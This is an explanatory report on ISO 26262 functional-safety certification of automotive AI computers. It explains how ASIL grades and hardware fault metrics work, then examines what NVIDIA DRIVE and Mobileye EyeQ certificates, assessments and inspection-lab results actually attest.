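# ISO 26262 certification of automotive AI computers: NVIDIA DRIVE, Mobileye and other suppliers

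## What an ISO 26262 certificate for a chip or operating system attests

ISO 26262 is the international standard for functional safety in road vehicles. Functional safety means the absence of unreasonable risk from hazards caused by malfunctioning electrical and electronic systems. The International Organization for Standardization (ISO) first published the standard in 2011, adapting a general industrial standard, IEC 61508, to cars. The current second edition, published in December 2018, added guidance for semiconductors. The standard is voluntary, but customers in the car industry expect suppliers to show that they follow it.

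Suppliers such as NVIDIA and Mobileye sell the computers that run neural networks in cars. These platforms consist of a board, system software and a system-on-a-chip (SoC), the core component, which combines processors, accelerators and interfaces on one piece of silicon. Suppliers often market them with phrases like "ASIL D certified". ASIL stands for Automotive Safety Integrity Level, a grade of rigour from A (lowest) to D (highest). The grade derives from a hazard to people on the road, not from how safely the car drives, and reaches the chip only after several steps.

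### From a hazard to a requirement on a chip

Automatic emergency braking applies the brakes when sensors detect an obstacle ahead and the driver does not react. In *Hazard and Safety Analysis of Automated Transit Bus Applications*, Becker, Nasser and Brewer (2020) of the US Department of Transportation's Volpe Center applied the ISO 26262 method to this function in a generic 40-foot city bus. They first listed hazards at the level of the whole vehicle, including braking hard with nothing in the bus's path and failing to brake at all. They rated both of these ASIL C and braking too weakly ASIL B.

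Three estimates determine the grade. Severity runs from S0 (no injuries) to S3 (life-threatening or fatal injuries). Exposure, from E0 to E4, is the likelihood that the vehicle is in a situation where the failure would do harm. Controllability, from C0 to C3, is how hard it is for the driver or someone else to avert the harm. The standard combines the three in a matrix, but when every class is 1 or higher, adding the three numbers gives the same result. A total of 10 means ASIL D, 9 means C, 8 means B and 7 means A. Anything lower is "QM", which leaves the matter to the company's ordinary quality management.

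A failure that could kill a pedestrian in everyday city traffic is rated S3 for severity and E4 for exposure. If fewer than 90 per cent of average drivers could avert the collision, controllability is C3 and the result is ASIL D. For a bus, if 90 to 99 per cent of trained drivers could avert it, controllability is C2 and the result is ASIL C, even though the electronics may be identical in both vehicles. Outsiders can rarely check such ratings for real cars. Becker and colleagues wanted to compare their ratings with those for passenger cars, but found that most manufacturers keep them private for competitive and liability reasons.

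Each hazard with an ASIL then gets a safety goal, here "prevent loss of vehicle deceleration or braking". Part 10 of the standard, ISO's *Road vehicles* (2018), describes the steps that follow. A functional safety concept states what the system must do to achieve the goal, and a technical safety concept states how hardware and software will do it. Engineers then derive separate hardware and software requirements from these concepts. For the hazard of braking without cause, the goal might be "do not brake unless there is an obstacle". This might lead to "detect corrupted sensor data before it can trigger the brakes", and then to an error-correcting code in the chip's memory controller. *An Analysis of ISO 26262* (2017) explains that the goal takes the hazard's ASIL and that the requirements derived from the goal inherit it.

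An ASIL belongs to a requirement, so when a supplier speaks of an "ASIL D chip", the correct term is ASIL capability. The standard's vocabulary, Part 1 of ISO's *Road vehicles* (2018), defines this as the capability to meet *assumed* safety requirements of a given ASIL.

### Why one chip can carry two grades

A systematic fault is a mistake in specification, design or production, and it recurs whenever the same conditions arise. If braking software mishandles a particular closing speed, it does so in every car that runs it. A random hardware fault, such as a flipped memory bit, is a physical fault that appears unpredictably in a working part. Hardware can have both kinds of fault, but software has only systematic ones.

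Suppliers guard against systematic faults with traceable requirements, reviews, tests, and design methods that the standard recommends more or less strongly depending on the ASIL. For example, *An Analysis of ISO 26262* reports that for handling software errors, graceful degradation is highly recommended at ASIL C, while ASIL D also calls for independent parallel redundancy. These measures don't yield a probability of failure. According to ISO, an ASIL is mainly about systematic safety, with numerical targets for random hardware failures. Because those targets apply to hardware, a certificate for an operating system isn't based on a failure rate.

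Chip designers build in safety mechanisms against random faults. Shuler (2018), in *Fundamentals of Semiconductor ISO 26262 Certification*, lists error-correcting codes, parity checks, duplicated processing elements and built-in self-tests. A common form of duplication is lockstep, in which two processor cores run the same program and a circuit compares their outputs cycle by cycle. Lockstep detects a flipped bit in one core but not a programming mistake, because both cores run the same faulty code and produce the same output.

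A chip can reach a different grade on each of the two defences. Its developers may have followed an ASIL D process while its detection of random faults reaches only ASIL B, a combination found among NVIDIA's chips. This makes engineering sense because detection circuits take up silicon, and a car maker can add a second chip or an external monitor later to catch random faults, but can't add a careful design process after the chip has been designed.

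### Measuring random faults

The best-known hardware measure is the single-point fault metric, or SPFM. *ACCESS* (2024), a paper on engineering safety-critical systems, gives it as:

$$\text{SPFM} = 1 - \frac{\sum(\lambda_{\text{SPF}} + \lambda_{\text{RF}})}{\sum \lambda}$$

Here λ is a failure rate in FIT, or failures per billion hours of operation. Single-point faults (SPF) occur where there is no safety mechanism and directly violate a safety goal. Residual faults (RF) occur where a safety mechanism exists but does not cover them. The denominator is the rate of all faults in the safety-related hardware. The metric is therefore the share of the total fault rate that cannot violate the safety goal directly and undetected.

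A second ratio, the latent-fault metric, covers faults, such as a broken error detector, that stay hidden until another fault makes them dangerous. A third measure, the probabilistic metric for random hardware failures (PMHF), is an absolute rate.

| Measure | ASIL B | ASIL C | ASIL D |
|---|---|---|---|
| Single-point fault metric | at least 90% | at least 97% | at least 99% |
| Latent-fault metric | at least 60% | at least 80% | at least 90% |
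| PMHF | 100 FIT | 100 FIT | 10 FIT |

Shuler takes the two ratios from the 2011 edition, and the 2018 edition keeps them unchanged. *On the Application of ISO 26262 in Control Design for Automated Vehicles* (2018) gives the absolute rates. The standard only recommends the ratios for ASIL B but is stricter about them at higher grades. At any grade, a developer may instead derive the target from a similar, well-trusted design.

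A hypothetical chip has 1,000 safety-related faults per billion hours, of which 80 escape detection and could violate the safety goal. Its metric is 1 − 80/1,000, or 92 per cent, which is enough for ASIL B but not for C or D. The designers would have to reduce the 80 to 30 for C and to 10 for D. Those 10 FIT would still use up the entire ASIL D allowance in the bottom row of the table, and that allowance also has to cover the sensors, the wiring and the brake controller.

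A ratio can also make a reliable part look poor. Texas Instruments (2021) estimates that a small automotive chip, the TCAN1164-Q1, has a safety-related fault rate of 19.08 FIT and a single-point fault metric of 80.75 per cent, which is below the ASIL B target. Yet its estimated PMHF is 3.67 FIT, about a twentieth of the dangerous fault rate of the invented chip that passes. Such a part can still go into an ASIL B system because the standard applies the targets to the complete system (the "item"), where stronger hardware can make up for weaker hardware.

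Engineers calculate all these figures. They list the ways each part of the chip can fail, assign each failure mode a rate from industry handbooks, field returns or structured expert judgement, and estimate what share the safety mechanisms catch. This is manageable for a simple controller, but *On the Application of ISO 26262 in Control Design for Automated Vehicles* argues that automated vehicles need hardware several orders of magnitude more powerful, which makes many of the standard's detailed analyses very burdensome or even impossible. An assessor of a large SoC is in large part judging whether the estimates are reasonable.

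### Decomposition and "ASIL B(D)"

A system can meet a strict goal with components of a lower grade. Suppose a car maker rates unintended emergency braking at ASIL D. The designers could build two channels, one using the camera and one using radar, and let the brakes engage only if both detect an obstacle. A fault in one channel then cannot stop the car by itself, so each channel's requirement may be rated ASIL B. This is written "ASIL B(D)", where the first letter is the grade to which the engineers develop the component and the letter in brackets is the grade of the original goal. The standard also permits other splits of ASIL D, such as C(D) with A(D).

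This is ASIL decomposition, which requires the channels to be sufficiently independent. A shared power supply or a shared faulty software library can defeat it. ISO excludes the random hardware failure targets from decomposition, so the system must still meet the ASIL D targets. The independent checks on the work also stay at the level of the original safety goal. Requiring both channels to agree before braking makes a missed obstacle somewhat more likely, because a fault in either channel can prevent braking.

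A component with a B(D) certificate can therefore serve as one half of an ASIL D design, if someone supplies the other half. This notation is unrelated to the grades of the two-grade chip described earlier, where D refers to the development process and B to the detection of random faults.

### Components developed before the car is known

A chip maker sells the same SoC to many car makers and finishes the design before most of the cars exist, so it cannot carry out a hazard analysis for each vehicle. ISO 26262 lets it develop a safety element out of context (SEooC) instead. ELISA, a project on using Linux in safety-critical systems, describes this as an element developed with "assumptions of use for the assumed context of operation". The chip maker assumes what safety requirements its customers will have, designs the chip to meet them, and writes down the conditions under which its claims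 hold.

For emergency braking, the assumptions might include a self-test at every start, or software that reacts to a reported memory error within a fixed time. These assumptions can change the metric substantially. Suppose the invented chip's 92 per cent depends on an external watchdog, a small separate circuit that the car maker must fit, and that this watchdog catches 50 of the 1,000 faults. If the car maker leaves it out, the undetected faults rise from 80 to 130 and the metric falls to 87 per cent. The chip then no longer reaches ASIL B in that car, although the chip and its certificate are unchanged.

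For this reason the vehicle maker still has to make its own safety case, a structured argument with evidence that the system is acceptably safe for a specific use in a specific environment. The supplier contributes material to it. Design & Reuse's *Navigating ISO 26262 Part 11*, a guide from the chip-technology company Arteris dated August 2026, recommends that chip suppliers hand over their assumptions, the intended operating conditions, the available diagnostics and the limitations. Shuler, also of Arteris, says that a third-party certificate can help with the integrator's analysis but does not replace the duty to do one. Arteris sells designs to chip makers, so one might expect it to put more weight on certificates.

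### Who issues certificates, and for what

ISO publishes the standard but does not issue certificates. Private companies do, including the German TÜV organisations, exida and DNV. DNV's *Functional safety for road vehicles* lists assessment and certification alongside gap analysis, process improvement and training, all of which the supplier pays for.

ISO 26262 requires confirmation measures but not a third-party certificate. These measures are reviews of individual documents, audits of the process, and an assessment of whether the product achieves the standard's objectives. At ASIL D, the assessor must be independent of the developing department in management, resources and release authority. A colleague from another department can meet this requirement, so a supplier may comply fully without a certificate. Suppliers that have one should still expect customers to run their own audits.

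The word "certified" can also refer to very different things. A process certificate means that an auditor has examined a company's procedures and found them fit for developing products up to a stated ASIL. It does not cover any particular chip. A concept certificate covers an early design and means that the safety architecture could meet its targets if built as described. Only a product certificate covers a finished component in a stated version, together with its test evidence and, for hardware, its fault metrics. The equivalent for an operating system is a software certificate, which applies to a particular release in a particular configuration, so a later release needs to be reassessed. People can also hold certificates. Shuler mentions that more than 50 Arteris employees had qualified as functional safety practitioners through exida, which is evidence of their training but little evidence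 about any one product.

### Malfunctions and performance limits

All of these documents concern malfunctions. ISO 26262 applies if, for example, a flipped bit makes the emergency braking system detect an obstacle on an empty road. If the camera, chip and software all work as designed but the neural network fails to recognise a pedestrian against a low sun, the problem is a performance limit. It falls under a different standard, ISO 21448, on the safety of the intended functionality (SOTIF), which also covers foreseeable misuse. ISO 26262 expressly excludes the "nominal performance" of electronic systems, and the draft third edition of its Part 8, ISO's *Road vehicles*, which went to a twelve-week ballot on 14 October 2026, keeps that exclusion. Since 2024, a separate specification, ISO/PAS 8800, has covered the trained model itself.

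## NVIDIA DRIVE: from the Xavier chip to Halos OS

NVIDIA sells car computers under the name DRIVE. They were first built around the Xavier chip, then Orin and now Thor, and each runs a version of NVIDIA's operating system, DriveOS. The German assessor TÜV SÜD carried out all the assessments in the table below. The results come from NVIDIA's announcements, which give TÜV SÜD's conclusions but not the fault metrics or assumptions of use behind them.

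| Announced | Object | Grade | Status |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2020 | Xavier SoC | D systematic, C random | Passed final product assessment |
| By December 2022 | DRIVE OS 5.2 | B | Certified |
| April 2023 | Core development processes | D | Certified |
| April 2023 | Orin SoC | D systematic, B random | Completed concept and product assessments |
| April 2023 | Orin board; board and SoC combined | D | Completed concept assessment only |
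| January to May 2025 | DriveOS 6.0 | D | First "pending", then certified |
| June 2026 | Thor SoC | Not stated | "Inspection" |
| June 2026 | Halos Core, the successor to DriveOS | D, according to NVIDIA | "Inspection" |

### From Xavier to DriveOS 6.0

TÜV SÜD examined NVIDIA's process for developing Xavier, then the chip's architecture, and finally the finished product. *NVIDIA Xavier Achieves Industry First with Expert Safety Assessment*, which Hicok wrote for NVIDIA, reports that the audit covered 1,400 internal work products. Xavier has 9 billion transistors, six types of processor and thousands of safety mechanisms against random hardware faults. It reached only ASIL C for those faults, so a system with an ASIL D goal would still need help from outside the chip. Hicok's conclusion that developers can "meet the highest levels of safety with a single processor" therefore goes further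 than the result supports.

The operating system was certified next, at a lower grade than the hardware, and the gap lasted a few years. Burke reports in *Safe Travels* that TÜV SÜD certified DRIVE OS 5.2 for safety-related use in applications up to ASIL B. A repost of the news, *NVIDIA DRIVE OS earns safety certification*, dates from December 2022, and NVIDIA was still calling the certification "recent" in April 2023.

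NVIDIA's *Driving Toward a Safer Future*, published on 20 April 2023, announced the process certificate and the Orin results together. Orin performs up to 254 trillion operations per second, compared with Xavier's 30 trillion, but its grade for random faults is one step lower. NVIDIA gives no reason for the drop. Other parts on the board can make up for the lower grade, and TÜV SÜD found that the board meets ASIL D as a design, though not yet as a finished product. NVIDIA's safety report, updated after March 2025, still listed both the board and the combined system at the concept stage. The company's slides for a Linux conference later that year describe a "TüV Safety Assessed base platform" without the word "concept" (NVIDIA, 2025).

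Other descriptions are just as imprecise. An NVIDIA forum post, *DRIVE Orin achieves safety certification for ISO26262*, announces "safety certifications" for the chip and then describes the same two assessments, which TÜV SÜD carried out on Orin as a safety element out of context. In a May product brief, NVIDIA (2025) claims more than 30 "safety and cybersecurity certificates". The conference slides give the same number for "certificates and assessment reports", so some of the 30 may be assessment reports rather than certificates.

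DriveOS 6.0 shows how long the last step can take. In April 2023 NVIDIA said that TÜV SÜD would assess the 6.x series. In January 2025 NVIDIA quoted Martin Webhofer, the chief executive of TÜV SÜD Rail, as saying that version 6.0 conformed to ASIL D "pending final certification activities", and it used a similar phrase, "pending certification release", in a press release that month. When it launched its Halos safety programme in March, NVIDIA dropped the caveat and wrote that the system "conforms". The May brief is the earliest of these documents in which NVIDIA says that TÜV SÜD "certified" the system. The certificate, which raised the operating system from ASIL B to ASIL D, therefore probably dates from the first months of 2025.

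### Thor and Halos Core

NVIDIA's 2025 lists of certificates and assessments included Orin and DriveOS 6.0 but not Thor, the current chip. Thor runs DriveOS 7, which the certificate for 6.0 does not cover. That year, NVIDIA made its own claims about what Thor can do. *Take It for a Spin*, which announced a Thor kit for developers, states that the chip "meets" the industry's functional safety requirements. On a page for developers, NVIDIA lists support for "up to ISO 26262 ASIL-D use cases".

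In 2026 NVIDIA renamed the operating system Halos Core and began to use several words for its status. In a June blog post, NVIDIA called Halos Core "certified to automotive safety standards" and, one paragraph later, "compliant with ISO 26262 ASIL D". These terms differ because a supplier can comply without a certificate. In a press release of 22 June, NVIDIA (2026) referred to "TÜV SÜD's inspection of Thor SoC and Halos Core for ISO 26262". "Inspection" does not match any of the three steps that TÜV SÜD took with Xavier, and it could mean a completed product assessment or something much earlier.

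According to the same release, a second assessor, TÜV Rheinland, was inspecting IGX Thor, the industrial version of the computer, together with Halos OS for "certification readiness", which means it had not yet issued a certificate.

No later announcement establishes whether Thor or Halos Core has been certified for use in cars. NVIDIA's *Robotaxi and Autonomous Vehicle Safety*, as it stood in November 2026, cites development processes that TÜV SÜD has certified, but no certificate for either product. One may exist, but NVIDIA publicised its earlier certificates and would probably have publicised this one. The record supports only that TÜV SÜD has examined both products and that NVIDIA considers them compliant.

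### What certified CUDA and TensorRT attest

The certified versions of DriveOS include CUDA and TensorRT, which are used to run neural networks. CUDA lets programs use NVIDIA's graphics processors (GPUs), and TensorRT converts a trained network into a form that runs fast on a particular GPU. During development, TensorRT's builder finds or generates a kernel, a small program that does the arithmetic on the GPU, for each operation in the network. The builder then packs the kernels and the network's learned weights into a file called an engine. In the car, TensorRT's runtime loads the engine and feeds it sensor data.

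NVIDIA supplies the runtime in three versions. The standard runtime accepts any engine. The safety runtime accepts only engines the builder has made for safety use, and it is available only on the safety edition of QNX, a real-time operating system from BlackBerry. The proxy runtime imitates the safety runtime on ordinary development systems, but NVIDIA states in the DRIVE OS 6.0 documentation that the proxy runtime "is not certified itself". A car maker that runs its network on DriveOS with Linux is therefore not using certified TensorRT, even though the product name is the same.

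For safety engines, the builder also limits what a network may contain. NVIDIA's *Migrating Safety Runtime Code from TensorRT 10.x to 11.x* says that the build fails if an operation is outside the certified scope, with an error that identifies the layer. Version 10 first compared the network with a fixed list of permitted operations. Version 11 dropped this check because the list wrongly rejected some networks that the builder could handle, according to NVIDIA's release notes of 2 July 2026. A separate tool checks the kernels. NVIDIA also plans a "reference checker". It will run each compiled kernel on the target board with boundary test cases, calculate the same results independently on an ordinary processor, and report any layer where the two differ by more than a set tolerance.

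All of this concerns whether the GPU does the arithmetic that the network specifies. None of these tools tests whether the weights, which come from whoever trained the network, are any good. If a network mistakes a pedestrian for a shadow, its operations can still be in scope and its kernels correct, and the certified runtime will reproduce the mistake exactly. The certificate therefore supports a claim only about execution. Certifying execution is still useful, because a kernel that miscalculates could ruin a good network without anyone noticing in tests.

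Even when an engine runs correctly, its output can differ slightly from that of the original network. The July release lets safety engines on Thor store weights as eight-bit or four-bit numbers, which are much coarser than the 16-bit or 32-bit numbers developers usually use to train a network. The release notes also describe a known issue on QNX and Linux in which part of the output of some object-detection models differs too much from the reference. This happens because tiny numerical differences change which of several close candidates the network selects. If two possible objects score 0.412 and 0.411, for example, a difference of 0.002 can reverse their order. NVIDIA says that the highest-confidence detections remain accurate and suggests judging the models by those as well. A car maker should test both the original network and the engine that will go into the car. It has to test the engine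 again after an upgrade, because the 11.0.1 safety runtime does not accept engines from earlier versions.

The notes also show that part of Thor's safety software was unfinished that summer. NVIDIA released the QNX safety package for DriveOS 7.2.5 with "limited support" and warned of possible build errors, runtime errors and degraded accuracy. Some models that use sines and cosines could fail to load, and the suggested workaround was the proxy runtime, which is not certified. This workaround may be adequate for development but not for a car on sale. The notes appeared ten days after the press release about TÜV SÜD's inspection, though TÜV SÜD may have examined a different software release.

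### The layers of Halos OS

NVIDIA introduced Halos OS in March 2026 as a software foundation for level 4 vehicles, which drive themselves within set conditions without relying on a human driver. NVIDIA (2026) describes it as a three-layer architecture on "ASIL D-certified DriveOS foundations".

Halos Core is the bottom layer. Its hypervisor divides one computer into isolated partitions so that, for example, a crash in the entertainment system cannot affect the brakes. NVIDIA describes the layer's support for CUDA and TensorRT as safety-certified, but does not say this about the TensorRT Edge-LLM component, an open-source framework for running large language models in the car.

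The middle layer, Halos SDK, connects the driving software to the vehicle. It gives that software a common interface to the cameras, radars and lidars, so a car maker can replace a sensor without rewriting the application. It also includes a scheduler that runs tasks at predictable times, a framework for handling errors and a data recorder.

The top layer, Halos Applications, includes rule-based checks on the trained model. NVIDIA's own driving model is Alpamayo, a family of open models. Version 1.5 takes in video, the car's recent motion, navigation guidance and text prompts, and produces a path for the car and a written trace of its reasoning. NVIDIA combines it with deterministic functions, which always give the same output for the same input, such as automatic emergency braking, lane departure warning and blind spot monitoring.

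A diagram in the May 2025 brief outlines how the parts fit together. An end-to-end model, which goes straight from sensor data to a driving plan, runs beside a conventional system with separate stages for perception, prediction and planning. Guardrails account for anomalies and uncertainty. The car then follows either the end-to-end model's plan, once validated, or a fallback plan. For example, if the model plans to pull out around a parked van while the conventional system has detected a cyclist alongside, the guardrails should reject the plan and the car should wait behind the van.

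NVIDIA's safety page calls these "independent safety checks". They are separate from Alpamayo, but they still depend on detecting what is on the road, and the perception software described in NVIDIA's safety report uses both deep learning and conventional signal processing. A rule about cyclists, for example, can only apply to a cyclist that the software has detected. The ASIL D claim for Halos Core doesn't cover this layer either. In support of the layer, NVIDIA cites design analysis and a five-star rating from NCAP, a consumer programme that tests new cars.

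NVIDIA reports one outside assessment of its driving software, DRIVE AV. TÜV Rheinland examined the software against United Nations safety requirements for complex electronic systems, which are part of the rules for approving vehicles. By January 2025 it had assessed the "generic, non-OEM-specific parts" of a level 2 system, in which the driver must supervise at all times. The assessment did not cover the parts that each car maker adapts. In its published comment, TÜV Rheinland praises NVIDIA's processes and technologies but does not give an ASIL or mention a level 4 system or Alpamayo.

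There is little commercial experience to compare with these documents. In October 2026, Potter reported in *Volvo, Mercedes And VW Turn To Nvidia For European Self-Driving Push* that none of the European projects on NVIDIA's Hyperion platform was yet running as a full commercial service on public roads. Most still needed regulatory approval.

### The Halos AI Systems Inspection Lab

Since January 2025 NVIDIA has also inspected other companies' products through its Halos AI Systems Inspection Lab, which checks whether partners have integrated their hardware and software safely with NVIDIA's platforms. The first participants were Continental and Sony's image-sensor business. Ten more companies joined in March 2026, including the car maker Lucid, the lidar maker Hesai and the self-driving truck company PlusAI. By June NVIDIA counted more than 40, though that figure includes certification bodies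 and safety vendors.

A partner receives an inspection report and an inspection certificate, then takes them to a certification body or a vehicle approval authority, which makes its own decision on final approval. NVIDIA says that six certification bodies, including TÜV SÜD, TÜV Rheinland and exida, recognise the lab as part of their certification process. It does not say how much of the lab's work they accept without repeating it.

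The lab is accredited by the ANSI National Accreditation Board (ANAB), a US organisation that checks the competence of inspectors but does not inspect their clients' products. ANAB's *Certificate of Accreditation* (2025) is valid from 2 January 2025 to 2 January 2027 under ISO/IEC 17020, the international standard for inspection bodies. The accreditation covers functional safety, SOTIF, cybersecurity, several UN vehicle regulations and, under ISO/PAS 8800, the use of AI in safety-related functions. In June 2025, ANAB (2025) announced an extension to industrial, robotic and agricultural machines.

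According to ANAB's record, the lab verifies conformity in every field "by review of documentation". For functional safety, it mostly compares a partner's documents with NVIDIA's own requirements, such as the safety manuals for the DRIVE chip and operating system, which NVIDIA bases on ISO 26262. The AI entry cites ISO/PAS 8800 directly and names no NVIDIA manual. Under that entry, the lab can review a partner's evidence about a trained model, but its accreditation does not cover testing the model. NVIDIA said at the launch that it expected to add testing later.

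One objection is that NVIDIA has a commercial interest in the outcome of the inspections, since its partners' products help to sell its platform and a failed inspection could delay a customer. Liang (2026), in *Halos signals Nvidia's bid to make safety certification the robotics gateway*, sees a similar strategy in robotics, where NVIDIA makes no robots but supplies the companies that do.

Doug Leonard, ANAB's executive director, argues in ANSI's *ANAB Accredits NVIDIA Halos AI Systems Inspection Lab* (2026) that safety evaluations carry weight only if the evaluators can demonstrate competence and impartiality against recognised standards, and that accreditation provides this demonstration. That is a reasonable answer about impartiality, which means judging without bias, but independence is a separate matter. ANAB's record lists the lab as a "Type C (second party) body", and UAF, another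 accreditor, refers to these types as the "level of independence". Type A bodies must be independent of the companies whose products they inspect, whereas a type C body may belong to a company that designs or supplies such products, provided it has safeguards that keep the inspectors' work separate.

In June 2025, NVIDIA's head of industry safety, Riccardo Mariani, nevertheless described the lab's work as "rigorous, independent evaluation". The lab's check on a partner is not independent, at least in the standard's sense of the word, although ANAB's check on the lab is.

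How much this matters depends on what the lab is inspecting. NVIDIA wrote the assumptions of use for its chips and knows better than anyone what happens if a partner ignores them, so it is well placed to check that a sensor maker has followed the safety manual. A review under ISO/PAS 8800 requires broader judgement, for instance about whether a partner has enough evidence that its pedestrian detector works at night. NVIDIA has the same commercial interest in that review but no special knowledge of another company's training data, so a buyer has more reason to wait for the outside certifier.

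## Mobileye EyeQ and other suppliers

Mobileye has published far less about ISO 26262 than NVIDIA, although its products are in more than 230 million vehicles, according to its annual report for 2025. The company, based in Jerusalem and majority-owned by Intel, makes the EyeQ family of SoCs, which interpret camera images for driver assistance. In its announcements and on its product and compliance pages, it names the ISO 26262 grades it designed some of the chips for, but mentions no third-party certificate to the standard for any of them.

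### The grades Mobileye states

Mobileye announced EyeQ5 jointly with STMicroelectronics, which co-develops the EyeQ family. STMicroelectronics' press release, *The Road to Full Autonomous Driving* (2016), describes EyeQ5 as "designed for systems that meet the highest grade of safety" and gives that grade as ASIL B(D). The highest grade is D, and a B(D) component is only one part of a system that reaches it. The companies did not expect engineering samples until 2018, so in 2016 the grade could only be a target. In an older product page, *The Evolution of EyeQ*, Mobileye writes that it develops EyeQ chips for systems that require ASIL D, which is a requirement for the whole system rather than a rating of the chip.

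EyeQ6 Lite is a small chip for a single front camera. Mobileye delivered the first production-candidate chips in April 2024, when 46 million vehicles were already due to use EyeQ6 Lite. The company wrote that it had designed the chip to meet "ASIL-B level safety" but did not name an assessor (Mobileye, 2024).

Mobileye gives no grade for EyeQ6 High, the larger chip, in any of its three main descriptions: the introduction, *Meet EyeQ®6* (2022); a later overview, *The fast lane to higher levels of autonomy with the EyeQ™6 SoC* (2025); and the current product page, *EyeQ™*. This chip is used for the more demanding driving systems. Two EyeQ6 High chips run SuperVision, which drives hands-off while the driver watches the road; three run Chauffeur, which lets the driver look away; and four run Mobileye Drive, which has no driver. Mobileye may well give its customers a grade and a safety manual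 in confidence, as chip suppliers often do.

In AnandTech's *An Exclusive Interview with Mobileye CEO Prof. Amnon Shashua*, Shashua explained how EyeQ Ultra, a chip then planned for self-driving cars, could serve in an ASIL D system despite its lower ASIL B grade. Mobileye would pair it with an external ASIL D microcontroller, a small, simple processor. Inside the chip, designers would split the 64 accelerator cores into two groups of 32 that back each other up. A separate small EyeQ6 chip would process images from some of the cameras so that the car could keep operating after a failure.

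This is a common way to build such a system, but combining an ASIL B chip with an ASIL D microcontroller doesn't automatically make an ASIL D system. The microcontroller can check that the large chip is running and perhaps that its two halves produce matching results, but it has far too little computing power to interpret the images itself. As with lockstep cores, two halves that run the same faulty software will produce the same wrong answer, and the usual conditions for decomposition apply. Mobileye's annual report describes a comparable arrangement for Chauffeur, with two EyeQ6 High chips on one board and a third on another, and says that the two boards provide "functional safety redundancy". That description doesn't give an ASIL for either board.

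### What is on the compliance page

On its security and compliance page, Mobileye says it has obtained ten certifications, which do not include ISO 26262. Four cover information security and privacy. These are TISAX, a German car industry scheme, and ISO 27001, 27017 and 27701. The others are ISO 9001 for quality management, ISO/IEC 17025 for laboratories, ISO 14001 for environmental management, ISO 45001 for health and safety at work, ISO 50001 for energy management and IATF 16949, the car industry's quality standard.

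Three of the ten entries might seem to concern chip safety. One is ISO 9001. According to *Certificate No. I28914* (2024), IQC audited Mobileye's quality management system, which covers its research and development. The certificate dates back to 2006 and does not name a chip or an ASIL. The laboratory entry is based on A2LA's *Scope of Accreditation to ISO/IEC 17025:2017* (2026), which lists environmental tests on car parts at a Mobileye site in Haifa, including temperature shock and damp heat. These tests help find parts that will fail early, but they don't measure how many faults a chip detects in use.

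The IATF 16949 entry links to a letter from Mobileye, *IATF 16949*, rather than a third-party certificate. In it, the company declares its own compliance based on internal audits and management reviews, and says that all its manufacturing partners hold the certificate. Mobileye has other companies make its products, which may explain why it has only a letter.

The absence of ISO 26262 from this page is weak evidence about Mobileye's engineering. The page is mostly about data protection and also omits the two TÜV SÜD results described below, so Mobileye evidently does not list every outside review there. An outsider can conclude only that nothing public confirms the grades. Mobileye could change that without hiring a certifier, for example by publishing estimated fault rates for EyeQ6 Lite, as Texas Instruments does for the small chip discussed earlier. A buyer would learn more from those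 figures than from the phrase "ASIL-B level safety".

### Chip and perception software in one product

A car maker that buys NVIDIA's Orin can run a neural network from any source on it. With EyeQ, Mobileye also supplies the software that detects pedestrians, lanes and other cars, and it designs the chip to suit that software. Its safety claims therefore extend to things a chip can't do alone. The ASIL B claim concerns only malfunctions, but in the same sentence Mobileye also wrote that it had designed EyeQ6 Lite to meet the European Union's General Safety Regulation and the consumer crash-test programmes of dozens of countries. Passing a test in which a car has to brake for a dummy pedestrian also requires a trained detector, a camera and brakes.

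This arrangement helps with assurance because one company knows both the chip's faults and the network's weaknesses. It also means a car maker that did not train the detector depends on Mobileye for evidence about it.

The division of labour has become less clear since EyeQ5. Car makers can now put their own software on the chip, and Mobileye expects EyeQ6 High to take over parking, driver monitoring and the display of camera views, which used to need separate computers. Someone then has to isolate the braking software from the rest, as NVIDIA does with its hypervisor. In its 2025 overview, Mobileye suggests that car makers could add functions while keeping the core safety features "without the need for re-homologation and validation processes". That is optimistic, because if the new software shares memory or processing time with emergency braking, the car maker has to analyse the effect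 of the change even if the braking software itself is unchanged.

For its more automated products, Mobileye also claims a "quadratic" gain from combining a camera subsystem with one that uses radar and lidar. Its annual report describes a design in which the whole system fails only if two subsystems fail at once. If each subsystem had a one in 10,000 chance of a dangerous error in any given hour, and the errors were independent, the chance of both erring in the same hour would be one in 100 million. But if one in a hundred of those errors had a cause that affected both subsystems, such as heavy spray from a lorry, they would fail together about once in a million hours, a hundred times as often. The benefit therefore depends almost entirely on how independent the errors are, which has to be measured on the road and cannot be inferred from the chip's ASIL.

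### Two results from TÜV SÜD

TÜV SÜD, the assessor behind NVIDIA's automotive certificates, has also reviewed Mobileye's work. Neither of its two 2026 results is an ISO 26262 certificate.

The earlier result, from March, concerns Mobileye's safety management system for level 4 driving, which sets out who is responsible for safety, what the policies are and how they apply to development, testing and deployment. Mobileye (2026) reports that TÜV SÜD auditors spent a year reviewing this system at several locations around the world. They then formally recommended a "System Conformity Audit Report", which indicates that the system conforms to the relevant requirements of Regulation (EU) 2022/1426. This regulation governs EU approval of automated driving systems for fully automated vehicles.

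Mobileye's headline in May was "TÜV SÜD Certifies Mobileye's AV Safety Approach for SAE Level 4", but the article below it uses "formal recommendation", as does S&P Global's *TÜV SÜD issues formal recommendation for Mobileye safety management system*. The difference matters because in Europe a national authority decides whether to approve a vehicle, and a testing company's recommendation contributes to that decision. Mobileye also writes that the recognition reflects "production ready AV systems", but the review it describes dealt with the organisation that develops the systems. Mobileye's annual report, published the same year, still placed Mobileye Drive in development, testing and validation.

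On 22 October 2026 Mobileye announced an inspection certificate for its process for developing automatic emergency braking. The certificate relates to ISO 21448, which deals with hazards that arise without a malfunction. In the summary of its Chinese-language release, Mobileye (2026) says that TÜV SÜD's independent audit confirmed that the development process conforms to the standard, and 全球TMT's *Mobileye获TÜV南德首张AEB检验证书* (2026) also specifies that the assessment was of the development process. According to Gasgoo's *Mobileye Receives TÜV SÜD's First AEB Development and Testing Certificate* (2026), the auditors examined the process and the measures Mobileye uses to identify, assess and reduce risks, including those from the inherent limits of sensors and perception. Almog Shany, Mobileye's chief safety officer, said that they had examined whether processes were repeatable, risk assessment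 was systematic and responsibilities were clear.

This audit comes closer to assessing the trained model than anything in ISO 26262. It establishes that Mobileye looks methodically for cases in which its detector fails, but it doesn't show how many remain. Two companies could follow the same sound process, yet one's detector could miss one pedestrian in a hundred at night and the other's one in ten thousand. Mobileye and the press call the certificate TÜV SÜD's "first" for emergency braking, which may only mean that no other company had asked for one.

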